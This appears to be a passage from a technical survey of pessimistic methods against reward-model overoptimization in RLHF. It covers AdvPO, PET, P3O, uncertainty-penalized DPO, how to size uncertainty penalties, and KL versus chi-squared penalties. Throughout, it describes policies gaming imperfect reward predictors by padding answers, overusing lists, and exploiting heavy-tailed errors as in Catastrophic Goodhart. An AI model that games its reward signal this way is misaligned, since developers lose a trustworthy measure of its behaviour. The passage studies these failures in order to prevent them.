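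The difference between the two penalties depends on how much the vectors vary in direction. If the vectors for 100 prompts have equal length and are all perpendicular in the geometry that $M$ defines, AdvPO's penalty is a tenth of the per-response average. If they all point the same way, the two penalties are equal. AdvPO therefore penalizes a policy that has learned to pad every answer as much as the per-response method does, which is useful because overoptimization often produces uniform habits like this.

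The proof compares the sizes of the penalties at the same $k$ and doesn't establish which one leads to a better policy. A developer could make a per-response penalty milder by choosing a smaller $k$. But no choice of $k$ makes that penalty account for the fact that the risks of A and B cancel.

### How AdvPO performed

In the main experiments, the predictors learned from human preferences, and the policies had 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order. When its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie, three people voted. The table gives AdvPO's wins and losses as percentages of 200 prompts on the assistant task and 100 on TL;DR. The rest are mostly ties.

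| Opponent | Assistant: wins | Assistant: losses | TL;DR: wins | TL;DR: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 | 20.0 | 75 | 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 | 25.0 | 55 | 39 |
| Per-response penalty, same uncertainty estimate | 36.0 | 24.5 | 67 | 30 |
| Per-response penalty, three 3B predictors | 43.0 | 30.5 | 77 | 20 |
| Per-response penalty, LoRA ensemble | 65.5 | 19.0 | 84 | 16 |
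| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 | 30.5 | 74 | 17 |

AdvPO beat every alternative, including a per-response penalty based on the same uncertainty estimate. That comparison comes closest to testing policy-level pessimism, but AdvPO also used reference responses. These made a large difference on TL;DR, where AdvPO beat a version without them by 74 to 17. Zhang and colleagues did not compare that version with the per-response penalty, so it is unclear how much of AdvPO's advantage comes from treating the policy as a whole. When ordinary PPO also had the references, AdvPO's lead over it on TL;DR shrank to 55 against 39. Two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight.

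### Making the reward predictor itself pessimistic

AdvPO recalculates the worst case as the policy changes. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the pessimism into the predictor before the final policy optimization begins. Their method, PET (pessimistic reward fine-tuning), solves

$$\min_r \; \max_\pi \; \big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]\big) + c\,\mathcal{L}(r),$$

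where $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the predictor's loss on the labelled comparisons and $c$ sets how closely it must fit them. The inner maximum covers only policies that use best-of-$n$ sampling. This restriction makes the problem much easier, because under any given predictor the best such policy is simply the one that selects responses by that predictor's own scores. PET therefore has no second language model to train. Starting from an ordinary reward predictor, it repeats three steps:

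1. The supervised fine-tuned model writes 64 responses to each prompt in a batch, and the predictor picks its favourite.
2. The reference policy writes another response to each prompt.
3. A gradient step lowers the favourite's score relative to the reference response while keeping the predictor accurate on the comparisons.

PET never calculates an uncertainty. Lowering a response's score makes the fit worse if the comparisons support a high score, but barely affects the fit if they contain little information about the response.

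Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-$n$ sampling with the resulting predictor does nearly as well as any other best-of-$n$ policy that the comparisons cover. They also make a stronger practical claim that a developer can optimize a policy against this predictor without a KL penalty. They tested this claim on TL;DR, using 1-billion-parameter models for both policy and predictor. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model judged how often the policy's summary was better than a human-written one.

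| Predictor used in PPO | Win rate with KL penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without KL penalty | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic (PET) | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the KL penalty, PPO ruined the policy trained on the ordinary predictor but not the one trained on the pessimistic predictor. The successful policy moved very far from the reference policy, so a large KL divergence does not by itself imply overoptimization. Adding the KL penalty to PET lowered the win rate, probably because the penalty and the pessimistic predictor together made the policy too cautious.

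The theorem doesn't explain this success. Best-of-64 sampling has a KL divergence of only about 3.2 from the model it samples, while PPO reached 114, far outside the range of policies that PET trained against. A fixed reward function also can't express the value of balancing risks. In the formal-and-casual example, the reward function that makes the highest score as low as possible has $w=0$, which gives A and B a score of 1.0 each. An optimizer could then choose A every time, even though the worst-case score for doing so is 0.5.

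The gains over well-tuned alternatives were modest. PET raised best-of-64's win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%, but PPO with PET scored only 0.6 points above ordinary PPO with a KL penalty. Head to head, PPO with PET won 57.2% of the time against ordinary PPO and 50.1% against direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference comparisons without a separate reward predictor.

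On IMDB, the task is to continue a movie review in a positive tone. The sentiment model that labelled the training pairs also scored the results, so the true reward is known. PPO with PET reached 98.3% in one run, compared with 95.0% for DPO and 91.8% for ordinary PPO. However, its average over two random seeds was 96.1%, so the other run scored 93.9%, below DPO. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only relatively small models on a few tasks with a fixed set of labels.

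### General preferences and direct preference optimization

People might prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, which a single score per response cannot represent. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a model that predicts which of two responses people prefer, and seeks a policy that no opponent beats more than half the time. Pessimism can backfire here by making the policy choose responses that nobody has evaluated. Suppose the data show response 1 always beating response 2 but never include response 3. In the worst case, response 3 beats both, and the only sure way to avoid losing to it is to choose it too. The pessimistic policy therefore chooses response 3 half the time, which guarantees it a 25% win rate. Gupta and colleagues fix this by restricting the opponent to policies that the data cover well.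 The learned policy then chooses response 1, and they prove that, up to an error term, no covered policy beats it more than half the time.

Their practical algorithm, P3O, trains the preference model against the policy while keeping the model's predictions close to the original ones. It can therefore search for a plausible preference model that rates the policy's habits poorly, whereas an ensemble contains only the predictors that its random seeds produced. This may help with the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found. On the assistant task, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm turned nearly every response into a list, while P3O stayed closer to the human data. P3O's summaries also settled at about the length people had preferred, and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose them over DPO's 65% of the time. On the assistant task, it chose a non-pessimistic algorithm's longer answers over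 P3O's 67% of the time, but an evaluation that also rewarded conciseness favoured P3O.

Pessimism can also enter DPO, which relies on the fact that a policy $\pi$ is optimal under a KL penalty for the reward $\hat r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, up to a constant for each prompt. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, subtract each response's uncertainty $v$ from its reward before making this substitution. The loss for a preferred response $a$ and a rejected response $a'$ becomes

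$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(a') + v(a)-v(a')\big).$$

Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty gives an uncertain preferred response a smaller boost, but if both responses are equally uncertain, the penalties cancel and the pair trains the model at full strength. Houliston and colleagues favour multiplying each reward by $e^{-v/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets the strength. This shrinks rewards toward zero, which lowers positive rewards but raises negative ones, so it is pessimistic only about responses with positive rewards. With GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters), the best average reward was 0.099 for multiplication, 0.021 for subtraction and -0.001 for ordinary DPO, each with a standard error of 0.011. The ensemble that supplied the uncertainties also scored the results, and it agreed with human labels only 67% of the time. Ahmed, Wang and Wang have since proposed a version of DPO that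 optimizes for the worst-case reward function in a set determined by the data. They obtain the policy by fine-tuning an ordinary DPO model.

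## How large the uncertainty penalty should be

Most pessimistic methods require the developer to choose a coefficient for the uncertainty penalty. In the three-response example, the lower bounds are $0.6-0.05k$ for A, $0.8-0.25k$ for B and $0.9-0.5k$ for C. B, the best response, has the highest lower bound only when $k$ is between 0.4 and 1. With a smaller $k$, the method selects C, whose true reward is 0.7 lower than B's. With a larger $k$, it selects A, whose true reward is 0.2 lower than B's. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the variance instead of $k$ times the standard deviation, the method selects B when $\lambda$ is between 0.53 and 3.33.

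These ranges depend on how wrong the estimates are. If C's one lucky label had matched its true reward of 0.1, every $k$ from 0 to 1 would have selected B. Developers see the estimates and standard errors but not the actual errors, so they need another way to set the coefficient. They can choose an acceptable probability of failure, test several values against new labels, or derive the coefficient from a formula.

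### Fixing a failure probability

Theorists usually choose a small probability $\delta$ that the lower bound exceeds the true reward, then calculate the $k$ that gives this probability. For a single response with normal errors, $\delta = 5\%$ gives $k = 1.64$, which is already too large to select B. With $k$ in the range from 0.4 to 1, the bound holds only 66% to 84% of the time.

The coefficient grows with the number of responses for which the bounds must hold at once. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses $\sqrt{2\log(m/\delta)}$ standard errors for $m$ options. With $\delta = 0.05$, that is 2.9 for three options and 5.8 for a million.

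Predictors that are linear in many features need a far larger $k$. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) cites a method called FlatOPO that uses $k = \sqrt{5d\log(1/\delta)}$ for $d$ features. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 2,048 features, the width of the last layer in one 2-billion-parameter language model, this gives $k = 175$. Part of the increase comes from a loose inequality, since an ellipsoid that contains the true weights with 95% probability needs only $k = 46$. The rest comes from making the bound hold for every possible feature vector, including many that no response has. The guarantee for pessimistic selection requires the bounds to hold only for the selected response and the best one, but nobody knows in advance which responses those will be.

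### Testing against new labels

Labels that the developers kept out of training can show whether the uncertainty estimates have the right size. Suppose a predictor estimates that one response is better than another by $g$ points, with a standard deviation of $s$. Averaging the Bradley-Terry probability over that uncertainty gives approximately

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right),$$

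where $\pi$ is the number 3.14. With $g = 2$ and no uncertainty, people should prefer the first response 88% of the time. With $s = 2$, the figure is 78%. Developers can multiply all the standard deviations by a common factor and keep the factor that makes the held-out choices most probable.

Calibrating the standard deviation on held-out responses doesn't determine how many standard deviations to subtract. Those responses are also ordinary, whereas the penalty matters most for the unusual responses that optimization finds. Eisenstein and colleagues' predictors had similar accuracy on held-out labels but gave different scores to the summaries that one of them had selected.

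A more direct test is to train a policy with each of several values of $k$ and ask people to compare the policies' outputs. With 400 comparisons per policy, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so developers would struggle to detect differences smaller than about seven points. Human comparisons can therefore rule out a disastrous value of $k$, but using them to tune $k$ precisely would be very expensive.

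### Deriving the coefficient from an adversary

Hahami and colleagues derive a coefficient from the KL penalty. They start with a probability distribution $p$ over the reward of a response, which could come from an ensemble or a Bayesian last layer. An imaginary adversary may replace $p$ with a less favourable distribution $Q$, but must pay for moving away from $p$. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

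$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}.$$

The algebra resembles the earlier solution for the best policy under a KL penalty. Let $Q^*$ be the distribution proportional to $p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$, which gives more weight to low rewards. The expression in braces then equals

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

Only the first term depends on the adversary's choice, and its minimum is zero, at $Q = Q^*$. Therefore

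$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

If $p$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expectation is $\exp(-\mu/\beta+\sigma^2/2\beta^2)$, and the formula reduces to

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

In this case the adversary lowers the mean by $\sigma^2/\beta$, but its penalty for doing so offsets half of that reduction. This leaves a variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$, which is equivalent to subtracting $k = \sigma/(2\beta)$ standard deviations. The rule therefore subtracts more standard deviations from more uncertain responses.

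The mean and worst-case rules for ensembles are the two extremes of the formula. As $\beta$ grows, the adversary must stay closer to $p$, and $\tilde r$ approaches the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score. For an ensemble of $m$ predictors, $\tilde r$ is never more than $\beta\log m$ above that score.

The off-topic answer from the earlier ensemble example shows both limits. Its five scores were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 4.5, with a mean of 1.10. The last column applies the normal formula to these scores, using their sample variance of 3.6.

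| β | Exact formula | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.46 | -0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | -17.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.12 | -180 |

With a small $\beta$, the normal formula gives a value far below every score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues illustrate this problem with a ten-member ensemble. They still recommend the normal formula as the default for small ensembles, because a few scores give a poor estimate of anything beyond the mean and variance. For heavy-tailed distributions, they suggest penalties based on the lower quantiles instead.

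Changing the signs gives an optimistic version, $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which is $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ for a normal distribution. Hahami and colleagues obtain it by averaging a response's exponential weight, $e^{r/\beta}$, over its possible rewards. When the distribution is symmetric, the optimistic and pessimistic rewards are equally far above and below the mean. For the off-topic answer at $\beta = 1$, the optimistic reward is 1.85 above the mean and the pessimistic reward only 0.64 below it, because the outlying score is high.

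### Comparing the formula with practice

In their PPO runs, Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01, for which the formula gives $\lambda = 50$. They instead used $\lambda = 0.1$ in those runs and 0.5 for best-of-$n$. They found that most reasonable values worked and suggested that developers might not need to tune $\lambda$.

A difference in reward scale cannot explain this gap. If all rewards double, keeping the same best policy requires doubling $\beta$ and halving $\lambda$, so the product $\lambda\beta$ stays the same. The formula requires a product of 0.5, but the PPO runs had a product of 0.001, 500 times smaller.

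Miscalibration could explain a smaller gap between the tuned $\lambda$ and the formula's, but probably not a 500-fold one. If an ensemble's standard deviation is half the true uncertainty, its variance is a quarter of what it should be, and $\lambda$ must be four times larger to compensate. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a tuned $\lambda$ may be correcting for such errors. But to justify a coefficient 500 times *smaller* than the formula's, the ensemble's standard deviation would have to be about 22 times too large, whereas ensembles tend to understate uncertainty far from their training data.

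A likelier explanation is that $\beta$ limits two things in the formula, how far the policy moves from the reference policy and how far the adversary moves the reward distribution. Hahami and colleagues use the same coefficient for both limits for simplicity, and note that the adversary's could be $c\beta$, with $c$ chosen to reflect the desired pessimism. The PPO runs correspond to $c = 500$. But if $c$ can be chosen freely, the formula no longer determines the size of the penalty, and the developer has to tune a coefficient again.

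A large coefficient $\lambda$ also makes training sensitive to errors in the variance estimate. Hahami and colleagues point out that a variance estimated from five ensemble members has a relative error of $\sqrt{2/(5-1)}$, or about 71%. If the scores are normal, roughly one response in eleven gets an estimate below a quarter of the true variance. Optimizing over many candidates will select responses on which the five predictors happen to agree, and a large $\lambda$ strengthens this effect. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 200 members. A Bayesian last layer avoids this sampling error because it calculates the variance directly, though the variance can still be wrong for other reasons.

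The disagreement can be large. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) trained ten output layers on top of one shared language model, using the same preference data. On each of four benchmark datasets, the ten scores for a preferred response had an average variance above 4. The penalty for a variance of 4 would be 200 points with $\lambda = 50$ and 0.4 points with $\lambda = 0.1$. Raising the variance to 4.1 would add 5 points to the penalty with $\lambda = 50$ and 0.01 points with $\lambda = 0.1$.

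### Why a Bayesian might subtract nothing

Suppose the distribution over rewards is correct and the developer wants the highest expected reward. The KL-penalized objective is linear in the reward, so its expected value for any policy depends on the reward distribution only through each response's mean reward, and there is no reason to add a penalty or a bonus for uncertainty.

The main argument for pessimism is that an algorithm tends to select overestimated options. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies the same problem in decision analysis and calls the gap between the chosen option's estimate and its true value disappointment. For three equally good options with independent normal errors, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, according to a correction published in 2007 (the original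 paper gave 0.22). A developer who tests three equally good values of $k$ with 400 comparisons each should expect the winner's measured win rate to be about two percentage points too high.

Their remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a distribution describing what one would expect before seeing the data, and rank the options by their posterior means. If the prior and the error model are correct, the disappointment disappears, because each posterior mean is the expected true value given the data. The choice depends only on the data, so selecting the highest posterior mean introduces no further bias.

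In the three-response example, suppose rewards for responses to such prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Taking the posterior mean moves each estimate toward 0.5, and moves it further when its standard error is larger.

| Response | True reward | Estimate | Weight on the estimate | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 97% | 0.60 |
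| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 59% | 0.68 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 26% | 0.61 |

The Bayesian rule selects B without a penalty. Unlike a penalty, the Bayesian adjustment can also raise a reward. For example, if C's label had been 0.2, its posterior mean would be 0.42.

Gelman (2026), in the blog post *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse concerns overly optimistic estimates of value and doesn't mean the decisions are bad. When all options have the same prior and standard error, moving every estimate toward the prior mean leaves the ranking unchanged. The adjustment affects the choice only when some estimates are more uncertain than others, as they are here.

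Petrik and colleagues make a stronger objection to lower confidence bounds. They look for the policy with the smallest regret that the developer can guarantee with high probability, given the posterior distribution. Suppose one response has a known reward of 0.6, and another has a posterior mean of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.25. With $k = 1$, the lower-bound rule selects the known response, which has a 5% chance of earning at least 0.51 less than the uncertain one. Selecting the uncertain response instead carries a 5% chance of earning at least 0.31 less than the known one. The potential loss is larger with the known response because selecting it gives up the uncertain response's possible high rewards.

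They prove that penalizing uncertainty is guaranteed to increase this kind of regret even in very simple problems. Their algorithm minimizes bounds on the regret directly and can randomize between options. If both responses in the example had a mean of 0.6, choosing either one would leave a 5% chance of losing at least 0.41, and choosing each half the time would reduce the 0.41 to 0.25. Their algorithm outperformed FlatOPO in tests, but only on synthetic problems.

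### Reasons to subtract something anyway

The Bayesian argument depends on a correct posterior. In the example, the Bayesian rule selects B if the prior mean is between 0.29 and 0.72. A developer who wrongly believes that responses average 0.8 would select C. Reward predictors have no obvious prior, and an ensemble's scores are a rough substitute for a posterior distribution. The adversary in Hahami and colleagues' derivation gives some protection because it covers other distributions near the assumed one. It gives little protection against an error that all the predictors share, because such an error does not widen the distribution.

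A developer may also be risk-averse and prefer a reliable policy to one with a slightly higher expected reward. The standard interpretation of the exponential formula is that it gives the certain reward that a person with utility $-e^{-r/\beta}$ would accept in exchange for an uncertain one. Such a person would subtract $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ even with a correct posterior. At $\beta = 0.01$, this person would value a coin flip between rewards of 0 and 1 the same as a certain reward of 0.007. Few developers would deliberately choose to be that risk-averse, which is another reason to separate the two uses of $\beta$.

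Finally, a developer may want a guarantee that doesn't depend on a prior. As long as the confidence bounds hold, the lower-bound rule loses at most twice the uncertainty of the best response, whatever the true rewards are. Xiao and colleagues also cite Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiomatic argument from economics that people whose preferences satisfy certain conditions, including an aversion to uncertainty, must rank choices by their worst case over a set of possible probabilities. This justifies pessimism only for people who already have such preferences.

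### Whether pessimism is the best rule for fixed data

Xiao and colleagues asked whether pessimism has a better guarantee than other rules when no more data will arrive. They studied every rule that selects the option with the highest value of

$$\hat r(a) + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n(a)}},$$

where $n(a)$ is the number of observations of option $a$. A negative $\alpha$ is pessimistic, zero is greedy, and a positive $\alpha$ is optimistic. They proved that all these rules have nearly the same worst-case loss, as long as $\alpha$ is no larger in size than the width of the confidence bound. That loss is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of observations of the least-observed option. No algorithm can do much better.

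The worst case includes every possible set of true rewards, so an option with one observation might be the best or the worst. A pessimistic rule loses if the option is the best, and an optimistic rule loses if it is the worst.

Which rule does better depends on the problem. Pessimism works well when at least one good option has many observations, while optimism works well when there is a good option and every worse option has many observations, which is harder to satisfy. To compare the rules, Xiao and colleagues gave a random subset of the options unlimited data and the rest one observation each. With ten options, half of them with unlimited data, the bound on the loss is lower for pessimism than for optimism in at least 99.6% of cases. With two options, it is lower in at least half of cases. Simulations on synthetic problems gave consistent results, and optimism did better when the data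 contained few observations of the good options and many of the bad ones.

They also proved that no algorithm is close to the best on every problem. For any algorithm, there is a problem on which another algorithm with a comparable worst-case guarantee does better, and the ratio of their losses grows without limit as data accumulate. But both losses shrink exponentially in the problems used for the proof, so the difference between them soon becomes tiny. With 100 observations of each of two options, even a rule that picks the higher average makes the wrong choice about once in a trillion times.

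Pessimism performs better under a different criterion. Xiao and colleagues divided the loss on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value from the data. By this measure, pessimism is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while greedy and optimistic selection can be arbitrarily worse. The criterion favours algorithms that do well when the best option has plenty of data, which is exactly when pessimism works. Xiao and colleagues therefore describe the result as a characterization of pessimism.

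This does not contradict Rashidinejad and colleagues' finding that pessimism has a near-optimal guarantee with several contexts. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) explain in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* that Rashidinejad and colleagues fix how well the data cover the best option before they look for the worst case, whereas Xiao and colleagues do not. The case for pessimism therefore assumes that the data cover the best option well enough, which is plausible if the labelled responses come from a reasonably good language model. A developer who suspects that the best responses are missing from the data has less reason to choose a large $k$.

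### Putting the uncertainty into the KL penalty

Banerjee and Gopalan leave the predicted reward unchanged and use its variance to adjust the cost of leaving the reference policy. They maximize the predicted reward subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\!\left[\sigma^2(x,a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}\right] \le \varepsilon.$$

The penalty for changing a response's probability is larger when its reward is uncertain. One paper states that the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(\hat r/(\beta\sigma^2))$, so each response's predicted reward $\hat r$ is divided by its variance $\sigma^2$.

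That solution cannot be right when the variance differs between responses, because it depends on the zero point of the reward. In the three-response example, dividing by the variance gives 240 for A, 12.8 for B and 3.6 for C, which strongly favours A. Subtracting 1 from every reward should change nothing, yet the values become -160, -3.2 and -0.4, and C is now the favourite. Solving the problem with the condition that the probabilities add up to one gives

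$$\pi(a\mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(x,a)-\nu(x)}{\beta\sigma^2(x,a)} - 1\right),$$

where $\nu(x)$ adjusts to any shift in the rewards. With equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 1$, this policy puts 72% on B, 28% on C and almost nothing on A, for a true reward of 0.60. C stays close to its reference probability of 33% because its variance is high. The method thus limits how much the policy changes its use of uncertain responses, but unlike a lower confidence bound, it doesn't push the policy away from them.

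Banerjee and Gopalan prove that a related method, which limits squared distance instead of KL divergence, is no more likely than its unweighted version to produce a policy worse than the reference. In a simulation with 1,000 responses whose variances ranged from 3 to 100, weighting by variance reduced the standard deviation of the policy's reward from 0.13 to 0.04 without lowering the average. When the variances ranged only from 70 to 100, weighting made little difference.

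The language-model experiment was less encouraging. GPT-2 was trained to continue film reviews in at most ten tokens, with 40 policies for each method, and a larger reward model scored the results. The coefficients were adjusted so that both methods moved equally far from the reference policy in KL divergence.

| Policy | Average reward | Variance between policies |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.19 | 0.002 |
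| Variance-weighted PPO | 0.22 | 0.012 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.34 | 0.060 |

The weighted policies were more consistent, but they lost four-fifths of the improvement. They may not have been safer either. If the rewards are roughly normally distributed, about 39% of the weighted policies would score below the reference average, compared with 27% of the ordinary ones. Lower variance reduces the chance of falling below the reference only if enough of the average improvement remains.

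## When a KL penalty does the work of pessimism and when it fails

The ordinary KL penalty penalizes distance from the reference policy whether or not the reward is uncertain there, so Banerjee and Gopalan had to build the variance into it. Developers still rely on the ordinary penalty to prevent overoptimization, and Zhu and colleagues suggested it as a substitute for pessimism when the reward comes from a neural network.

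Substituting a KL penalty for pessimism makes some sense if the labelled responses came from the reference policy. A response with reference probability $p$ then appears about $np$ times among $n$ labelled responses, so responses with large penalties also have few labels. This may not hold if the labels come from another source. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, response A has a reference probability of 0.001 and 10,000 labels, and response B has a reference probability of 0.3 and no labels. The penalty for always choosing A is $0.1 \times \log 1000 = 0.69$, while the penalty for always choosing B is only 0.12, although only B is uncertain. Distance from the reference policy is also not harmful in itself, since PET's policy moved very far from it without a KL penalty and still improved.

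Even when the labelled data did come from the reference policy, a KL penalty can be much too weak.

### One overrated response

Suppose a response has a reference probability of 0.001 and a true reward of 0, but the predictor gives it a reward of 1. All other responses have true and predicted rewards of 0, and $\beta = 0.1$. The KL-regularized optimum multiplies the overrated response's weight by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which raises it from 0.001 to 22.0. The other responses keep their combined weight of 0.999, so the policy chooses the overrated response 96% of the time. The average predicted reward rises to 0.96, while the true reward stays at 0.

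A chi-squared penalty measures distance differently. It charges $\beta$ times the policy's coverage coefficient,

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}\right] = \sum_a \frac{\pi(a\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)},$$

averaged over prompts. The coefficient is 1 for the reference policy and larger for every other policy. (The chi-squared divergence is $C(\pi)-1$, and the constant makes no difference to the optimum.) A policy that always gives the response with reference probability 0.001 has a coefficient of 1,000, whereas its KL divergence is only $\log 1000 = 6.9$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the two penalties are 100 and 0.69. The policy expects to gain 1 in reward, so the KL penalty cannot stop it.

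To find the optimum under the chi-squared penalty, let $q$ be the new probability of the overrated response and $p$ its reference probability. The policy maximizes

$$q - \beta\left[\frac{q^2}{p} + \frac{(1-q)^2}{1-p}\right].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$q = p + \frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta} = 0.001 + 0.005 = 0.006.$$

The policy chooses the response about 0.6% of the time. A predicted advantage now raises the probability in proportion to $1/\beta$, rather than exponentially as in the KL solution.

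The calculation uses only the predicted reward, so neither policy would change if the response were as good as predicted. The policy with the KL penalty would then earn a reward of 0.96, and the one with the chi-squared penalty would earn 0.006. A developer would have to lower the chi-squared coefficient to 0.001 to give the response a probability of one half, and an overrated response would then get the same probability. The chi-squared penalty's caution is reasonable when there are only about 1,000 labelled responses, because this response has probably been labelled once or not at all.

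A developer could also hold the response at 0.6% by raising the KL coefficient to 0.56, but this would limit improvements on common responses. The table adds a second prompt with two responses that each have a reference probability of one half and rewards that differ by 0.2.

| Penalty | Probability of the rare, overrated response | Probability of the better common response |
|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 0.1 | 96% | 88% |
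| KL, β = 0.56 | 0.6% | 59% |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.1 | 0.6% | 75% |

The chi-squared penalty leaves more room for change among responses that the reference policy often gives.

### Why the chi-squared penalty is a lower confidence bound

Let $e(a) = \hat r(a) - r(a)$ be the error in a response's predicted reward. The policy's average error is a sum of $\pi(a)e(a)$, and each term is the product of $\pi(a)/\sqrt{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}$ and $\sqrt{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}\,e(a)$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

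$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{C(\pi)}\;\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^2\big].$$

If the labelled responses came from the reference policy, $\varepsilon^2$ is the predictor's mean squared error on the kind of data it was trained on. Developers can estimate this error and reduce it by collecting more labels. With comparisons, the error is in the predicted reward gap between the policy's response and one from the reference policy, and the same inequality holds.

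In the example, $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.001 because the only error has size 1 and probability 0.001. The KL-regularized policy has a coverage coefficient of 915, so its error can be at most $\sqrt{915 \times 0.001} = 0.96$, which is exactly the error it has.

The inequality contains the square root of $C(\pi)$, but the penalty is proportional to $C(\pi)$ itself. For any $\beta$, however, $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon \le \beta C + \varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$, because the difference between the two sides is a square. It follows that

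$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi) - \beta\, C(\pi) - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta},$$

where $J$ is the true average reward and $\hat J$ the predicted one. The last term is the same for every policy. Maximizing the predicted reward minus a chi-squared penalty therefore maximizes a lower confidence bound on the whole policy's reward, and nobody has to calculate the uncertainty of a single response.

The usual argument for pessimism then shows that the chosen policy falls short of any other policy $\pi^*$ by at most

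$$\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}\,\varepsilon + \beta\,C(\pi^*) + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}.$$

The second term grows with $\beta$ because a stronger penalty counts more against good policies, and the third term grows as $\beta$ shrinks because errors can then distort the policy. The best choice, $\beta = \varepsilon/(2\sqrt{C(\pi^*)})$, gives a total of $2\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}\,\varepsilon$, which is twice the uncertainty of $\pi^*$. This matches the bound for choosing among individual responses.

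### What a KL penalty requires of the errors

A KL penalty also gives a lower bound, but with a different final term. Applying the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to the errors instead of the rewards gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] \;\le\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\exp(e/\beta)\big].$$

The last term depends on an exponential moment of the error, which a few large errors can dominate. In the example, this term is 0.31, while the corresponding term for the chi-squared penalty is 0.0025. A low error on the training data keeps the chi-squared term small but does not guarantee that the exponential term is small.

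When the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ across the reference policy's responses, the KL term is $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, only twice the chi-squared term. In this case a KL penalty has much the same effect as a chi-squared one.

At the other extreme, the exponential moment is infinite and the KL penalty guarantees nothing. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, where the chance of an error larger than $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. It proves that some policies then have an arbitrarily high predicted reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the true reward has a light tail, these policies are no better than the reference policy.

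Their construction raises the total probability of all responses with a predicted reward above some threshold $t$ to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average predicted reward. The KL divergence is about $\frac{c}{t}\left[\log\frac{c}{t\,P(t)} - 1\right]$, where $P(t)$ was the original probability of exceeding $t$. The table shows the KL divergence needed to gain at least 10 points for two possible tails.

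| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | KL divergence if P(t) = 1/t³ | KL divergence if P(t) = exp(-t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can achieve the gain with almost no KL divergence by exploiting ever rarer and more extreme errors. With the exponential tail, the KL divergence needed stays near 10, and with a normal distribution it would grow with the threshold.

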